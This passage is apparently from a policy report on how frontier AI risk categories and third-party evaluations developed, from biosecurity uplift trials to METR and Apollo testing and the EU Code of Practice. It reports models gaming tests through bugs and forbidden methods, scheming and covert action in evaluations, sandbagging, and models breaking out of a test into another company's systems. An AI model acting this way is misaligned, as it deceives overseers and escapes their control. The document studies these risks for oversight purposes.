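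Expert intuition is a poor substitute for such trials. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting were closest, at 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

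The same survey gives a rough idea of how much a trial should matter. After respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate would rise to 0.7%, they said, if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. An attacker would also need a motive and would have to find the materials that the Active Site team supplied.

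Another criticism is that researchers have been testing the wrong people. A few experts with a model's help might do far more damage than many novices, but the Active Site trial provides little evidence about them. The METR post acknowledges that it covers a single threat model and calls for work on expert teams to begin now. Trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark, but developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks run on each model released in between.

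Using benchmarks and trials together is better than using either alone. Benchmarks have overstated what beginners can do in the lab, and a trial of last year's models may understate what this year's models can do.

Outsiders also need to know how a developer ran its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers' reports often omit basic details of their methods. They wrote a reporting standard with advice from 23 experts, some from AI companies. They ask developers to state, among other things, which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would rule it out. The standard allows developers to withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and vouches for the report.

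In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that existing EU requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Because companies choose their own methods and baselines, regulators struggle to compare the results. Most evaluations also focus on the ordinary public version of a model. They cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although these can change how much biological risk a model poses. GovAI recommends that providers report uplift in a standard format and tie each capability threshold to a specified response. If responses are not specified in advance, a developer can commission a rigorous test from outside specialists and still decide after seeing the result what, if anything, it has to do.

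## Independent evaluators and the risks of autonomy, AI research automation and scheming

Biosecurity specialists advise developers about a danger that governments have studied for decades. No comparable profession existed for hazards from an AI system's own behaviour, such as acting without human direction, automating AI research, or secretly working against its developers. A few small private organisations built many of the first tests for these hazards.

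METR began as ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had also worked at OpenAI. These ties make it harder to say who originated a category, because an idea that METR brought to OpenAI in 2023 may be one that METR's founders took with them when they left OpenAI a few years earlier. Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn runs, specialises in scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend.

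### Autonomy: from a test of GPT-4 to a research category

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals test whether the model, starting on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and become harder to shut down, all on its own. For the test, ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers tried this system on component tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server and hiring a person online.

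OpenAI reported in GPT-4's system card that the model was ineffective at replicating itself. The result was preliminary because ARC Evals, which ran the test, could not fine-tune the model and never tested the final version. Later in 2023, ARC Evals published a more systematic study of four AI agents, which could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks. It named the abilities it was testing "autonomous replication and adaptation".

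By then official documents were already mentioning the hazard. In July 2023 several companies promised the White House that they would consider models' ability to copy themselves in their testing. Anthropic's first safety framework, published on 19 September, made "low-level autonomous capabilities" one of the grounds for stronger safeguards. A week later ARC Evals published its general proposal for such frameworks, called "responsible scaling policies". The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published over the next eight months also covered autonomy. Google DeepMind's included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, nearly the same scenario that ARC Evals had tested on GPT-4.

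The textual evidence for outside influence is better here than for most hazards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has a research category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which is the evaluators' phrase. But the underlying worry predates ARC Evals' work. Writers on AI had discussed machines that acquire resources and resist shutdown long before 2023, and OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to GPT-4 specifically to assess this kind of risk. The evaluators turned the worry into a definition and a list of tasks that a company could run.

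Developers then became less interested in replication as a separate threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In April 2025 OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from model autonomy and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its research list, because it judged their threat models not yet mature enough.

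OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication makes it hard to promote to a tracked category. The model would have to survive, spread, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using an ability that another tracked category covers. A model that spread by breaking into servers would presumably count under cybersecurity instead. Replication is the hazard most clearly traceable to the evaluators, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now gives it its own threshold in these frameworks.

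### AI research automation: companies set the thresholds first

The three leading developers had each mentioned the automation of AI research in a framework before METR published its main comparison of models with human researchers, in November 2024. Their thresholds measure the same danger in different units.

| Date | Developer | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
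| October 2024 | Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| April 2025 | OpenAI (High) | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI (Critical) | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

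METR's comparison, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave the same problems to AI agents. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly beat the agents, and with 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high. The 2024 models found decent solutions quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

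RE-Bench gave developers a way to compare a model's research ability with a person's, but it did not introduce research automation as a hazard to track. METR's researchers justified the benchmark by pointing out that developers' safety frameworks already highlighted research automation. OpenAI's explanation for making self-improvement a separate category in 2025 is also consistent with the company refining its categories on its own. OpenAI described a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, and noted that the tests for it differ from those for long-range autonomy and replication. Better tests, which METR had helped to build, may have made that separation easier, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention METR.

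METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure this way because it often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

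METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This outside check therefore relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

Evaluators sometimes assess something other than the developer's threshold. In its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. METR had ten business days of access and did not try to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold.

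#### Has Anthropic's research already doubled in speed?

Benchmarks of a single model cannot answer that question well, because the answer depends on how a company uses its models. METR therefore sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

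METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own capability index, whose scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The same calculation for all developers' models gave 1.4 times, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

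In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

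METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the company had recently updated that threshold. METR's work helped the public understand a category that Anthropic already had and challenged the company's assessment of its own models, but Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

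### Scheming: evaluators made it testable

In its best-known study, published in December 2024, Apollo Research gave six frontier models a goal and placed them in simulated workplaces, where they came across information showing that their developers or managers wanted something else. The models then had an opportunity to act covertly. The tests showed that frontier models were capable of scheming in controlled settings. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training a model on explicit written rules against covert action would reduce it. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%.

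Critics doubted how much the scenarios revealed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared early work on scheming to the ape-language research of the 1970s, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and used too few control conditions. The comparison is fair for some early demonstrations but less damaging to the 2025 study, which measured rates across many more scenarios before and after a specific change in training.

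Four months after Apollo's first study, OpenAI listed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards among its research categories. Undermining safeguards covers deception by a model, collusion with the models that supervise it, and slow sabotage, such as planting weaknesses in safety code. Neither category has capability thresholds. If OpenAI discovers that a model rated High or Critical in a tracked category can also undermine safeguards, the company's case for the safeguards must hold up despite that ability. For sandbagging, OpenAI promises to use better testing methods or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

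Apollo is a plausible source for OpenAI's two categories, though OpenAI does not credit it for either. Apollo had tested o1 for OpenAI before its release, in scenarios that included deliberate underperformance and interference with oversight. But researchers at Anthropic had published a study of sabotage in October 2024, two months before Apollo published, with separate tests for sandbagging, "undermining oversight" and inserting bugs into code. Those subjects match OpenAI's definitions at least as closely as Apollo's do. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment, a related hazard, to its framework in February 2025, and its staff had also worked on the problem for years. Most likely, company and outside researchers developed the threat model together, and Apollo's tests made it easier to take seriously.

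Apollo has had a clearer effect on what OpenAI tests. By November 2025, OpenAI listed scheming alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as a key area for independent evaluation, although it had no tracked category for scheming. Outside evaluators can therefore regularly test for a hazard even when that hazard is not grounds for stopping a release.

Scheming has become more central to Anthropic's framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report. Ten months later, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" was listed first among the threat models in Anthropic's full risk report, ahead of automated research and of chemical and biological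 weapons. Anthropic staff wrote the pilot as practice for possible future obligations under the framework, so METR was checking a threat model that company researchers had developed.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used its own threat models and tried to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage inside a lab the assessment should cover, and concluded that a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

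### From testing models to examining companies

A model may cause trouble inside a company months before its release, when no outsider has seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing the final version is not enough. Another is that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. Nobody can measure this by sending questions to the model.

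For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR used this evidence to assess whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have done so on a small scale but could not have made such an operation highly robust. METR expected that agents would be better able to make one robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

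The report assessed companies rather than models, so METR could repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model launch. It is also the best example of evaluators applying a single threat model to several developers, regardless of what their own frameworks cover. Meta, for example, took part even though its framework had not covered autonomy in 2025.

METR's October review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower and drew only on the company's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made the reviewers think its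 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Such reviews can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated review anticipated.

#### Evaluators inside the building

Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the policy institute GovAI, that evaluators should work inside the companies. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

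METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

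After the Hugging Face incident, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI named its first four groups on 16 November. Each has a specific subject:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls.
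- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans a second assessment of its monitoring, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

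Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the programme as a whole in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

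Von Arx's criticism is especially relevant to risk lists. An evaluator who answers a question agreed in advance can find out whether a known hazard is worse than the company thought, but needs some freedom to explore beyond that question to find a hazard nobody has listed. Charnock and colleagues hope that embedded work will eventually reveal such "unknown unknowns", but their minimum programme covers three known subjects: monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models. Among OpenAI's four groups, METR seems to have the most freedom, since it can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

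### Who pays, who grants access and who approves the text

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI promises that no compensation depends on the results. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment but used computing that the company provided for free, and Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI.

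Refusing payment frees an evaluator from one source of pressure but not from a larger one, the company's power to withdraw access to the unreleased models being evaluated. OpenAI's sample contract terms of 2025 gave the company approval over publications and treated any work that used an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

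Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom, though unevenly.

| Assessment | What evaluators could use | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR on four companies | Their best internal models and non-public information | Each company could redact its own information or quietly withdraw; none could veto the report |
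| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction rights, neither of which Anthropic used |
| METR at Anthropic | Interviews and internal data | Redaction of non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
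| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Redaction; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Redaction can matter a great deal even when the company leaves the conclusions alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry in a report on speeding up AI research, but readers must take the most important part of the argument on trust. METR at least had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

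Apollo has negotiated a similar right. It may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges also points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its people and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

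METR accepts much of this. In its report on the four companies, it says that its dependence on good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and individual judgments. METR objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by the report's conclusions. After the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. It told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

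METR's candour makes its published findings more credible, and it has contradicted Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which counts against the view that it only endorses what companies say. But candour does not address Gyges's point about power. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a developer can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator. In METR's spring exercise, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

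More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for full editorial control, several evaluators per company, and no other significant commercial business between evaluator and developer. Goodfire may not meet the last condition. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

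OpenAI published its own expectations four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security and can protect the public. But choosing the areas lets the company under assessment decide what evaluators should look for.

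### What happens to the findings

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and counted how often companies responded to the findings. Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

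The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a developer that quietly fixes a problem, or announces a fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. But outsiders cannot tell those cases from neglect. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report at least quarterly and that the company then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, to a government agency.

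Better follow-up would not settle which hazards receive this attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, which suits evaluators who have spent years studying scheming and autonomy. Transluce also researches child safety, but its pilot at OpenAI does not cover that subject.

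## How the EU Code of Practice chose its four systemic risks

Independent evaluators can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer decides what to do about their findings. The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more influence. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whether or not their own frameworks mention them. The Act defines these risks only in general terms, so the specific list comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted between October 2024 and July 2025. They released three drafts for comment, so outsiders can see when they added or removed each hazard.

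### What the Code does

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to products other companies build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

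The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. It calls the Act relatively vague about what providers of such models must do in practice, and the Code is meant to supply the details.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Signing gives them a ready-made way to show the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that they are meeting their legal duties. The final text, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show in another way that it meets them. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025,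 the Commission could have issued common rules of its own, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

### Who wrote it and who commented

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, Yoshua Bengio the technical safeguards group, and Marietje Schaake the governance group. These three and their six vice-chairs wrote the chapter that contains the risk list.

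Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including observers from member states and other countries, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They could comment in writing and in working-group meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Everyone had to work quickly. For example, the third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and comments were due by 30 March.

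From the second draft on, the chairs explained their main changes, but when they explained the changes to the risk list, they didn't link any to a particular commenter. The evidence of who influenced the list therefore comes mostly from comparing proposals with later drafts.

### From six required risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six hazards for signatories to treat as systemic risks. The final text lists four. In the table, "required" means every signatory had to treat the hazard as a systemic risk, and "to consider" means every signatory had to consider whether it was one.

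| Hazard | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required, with persuasion and disinformation | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required if harmful | Required if harmful |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
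| AI research automation | Required | Merged into loss of human oversight | No separate entry | A possible source of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required if illegal | Required if illegal | Optional | To consider |
| Privacy | Optional | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | To consider | Optional | To consider |

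The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) moved AI research automation from its own entry into the category on human oversight. The chairs clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. A week earlier, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had complained in *EU AI Act* (2024) that research automation was not a risk or even a hazard, only something that could make other risks worse. This criticism may well have influenced the change, but the chairs had several hundred other submissions, some of which may have made the same point. OpenAI, by contrast, gave AI self-improvement its own category in April 2025.

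The removal of discrimination was more controversial. Like the first draft, the second required signatories to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but it no longer covered deliberate misuse. It also attributed the risk to models' "propensities", meaning their tendencies to behave in certain ways, while it described manipulation as specific to their high-impact capabilities. In the third draft, the chairs applied the Act's capability test more strictly. Discrimination was probably removed because they had already attributed it to models' tendencies, which made it hard to justify keeping under that test.

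The chairs had also published other considerations behind the December list. They asked whether major international documents, such as the interim International AI Safety Report, recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. The last two favour hazards that developers already test for. Companies had spent two years building tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so both easily qualified.

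The third draft also reduced what providers had to do about the optional risks. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, quotes the chairs' note that risk tiers were now mandatory only for the selected risks. A tier is a level of danger that a provider defines in advance, and each selected risk needed one that the provider considered unacceptable. A company that chose to examine discrimination would not have had to define an unacceptable level of it.

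### The objections of spring 2025

On 25 March, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary, and said this was "never the intention" of their agreement. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, although a court would start from the text of the Act.

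Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, then sent a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They complained mainly that the third draft no longer had providers investigate risks and instead let them pick which ones to assess. They expected this change to weaken other parts of the Code, because outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, and the provider could argue that it need not tell the companies building on its model about the rest.

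*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), explains that providers still had to consider the rights risks where they were reasonably foreseeable. They would then select a risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Critics usually called the rights risks "optional", which slightly overstates the change. CDT argued that the selection rule discouraged companies from looking for these risks. The CAIDP, a digital policy group that belonged to three of the working groups, also objected that the draft was moving further from the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

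### Why the chairs wanted a short list

The chairs' main legal reason was the word "specific" in the Act's definition. In a statement on the final text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they asked the Commission to clarify that providers' duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. This reading would exclude any hazard that existed just as much with older models, however serious.

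Their opponents also had a good textual argument. The definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, gives the spread of discriminatory content as an example of a systemic risk. According to the same recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT concluded that the Code should focus on the scale of a model's impact rather than on whether each risk came from a new ability. Neither side's reading fully fits the text, because the definition requires a link to advanced capabilities but gives no reason to presume that rights risks lack one.

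The chairs' other explanation in the third draft was that different laws would deal with the optional risks better. They pointed to the Act's own rules for finished AI systems and to EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. CDT replied that each of these leaves a gap:

- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
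- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require any assessment of rights risks.
- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly bind the company that builds the finished product, which may be unable to change the underlying model.

The last gap is the most serious, because a company that buys access to a model cannot retrain it. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses it. The comparison works less well for harms that depend heavily on how people use the product, since an engine does much the same thing in every car.

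Industry had practical reasons to want a short list. The civil-society letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter objects that all but one of these frameworks failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. (The exception was presumably Cohere's, which lists child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.) If the law took its hazards from the frameworks, it would also omit the hazards that the companies had left out.

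The companies could pressure the chairs because a voluntary code would have been of little use without signatories. Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft, and the trade bodies' early comments suggested that the third had not satisfied them either. According to Tech Policy Press, one participant in a civil society workshop spoke of the need to reduce the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. The Commission had some protection against a boycott because it could write its own rules, but doing so would have meant starting again.

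ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, thought the providers also had better access. Its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) complains that a few rounds of open feedback gave way to several closed-door workshops with providers in the final stages. There was a case for such meetings, because providers know best what they can test. The chairs also planned workshops for civil society, and at least one took place. But ALLAI doesn't trace any particular provision to a provider workshop, and without public minutes nobody who didn't attend could do so. Its evidence is the resulting Code, which it thinks relies heavily on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

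### Too many speculative risks, or too few risks?

Hugging Face agreed with ALLAI that the list followed the largest developers' priorities, but wanted a very different remedy. It complained in December 2024 that the list almost entirely missed the harm from companies putting unreliable AI into important services on a huge scale, which it considered the most likely kind. Its examples included a widespread computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and a model that wrongly summarises someone's history when an agency is deciding on their unemployment benefits.

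By March 2025 Hugging Face wanted fewer required risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyber offence as a concrete, measurable hazard, but proposed moving CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control to the optional list for at least two years. Hugging Face argued that without a scientific consensus on how to test for these hazards, only rich companies could produce something that looked like compliance, while small teams and open projects could not prove they had done enough. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this argument because many of these smaller developers use its platform, but the problem it describes is real.

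Later events have weakened Hugging Face's evidence, though. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, yet in 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The incident fell well short of humans permanently losing control, but it makes the hazard hard to dismiss as fiction. Hugging Face also cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current models. By July 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced stronger biological safeguards as a precaution. Hugging Face had a stronger objection to including manipulation, which was that the draft left each developer to decide what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation".

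ALLAI had asked for a longer list from the start. In its comments on the first draft, it proposed seven more systemic risks:

- displacement of workers and loss of skills
- too many products depending on a few similar models
- environmental damage
- large-scale unfair competition
- providers that become too big to fail
- loss of human agency
- broad effects on a fundamental right

Some of these hazards are effects of the whole industry, which a single provider could hardly measure by testing its own model. If ten companies' models together displace a million workers, no test of one model will show how many of those jobs it displaced. The chairs' question about what a provider can assess was a fair reason to leave such hazards off the required list, but a weaker reason to leave out discrimination, because researchers already test individual models for bias.

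### The final two-part design

The final text of 10 July 2025 does not label any risks optional. Every signatory must assess the four "specified" risks:

1. CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for example by making them much easier for an attacker to obtain.
2. Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
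3. Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also search for other risks. They start from the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition: harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To compile their candidates, they must draw on a long list of examples, including risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. Each signatory then decides which candidates are systemic.

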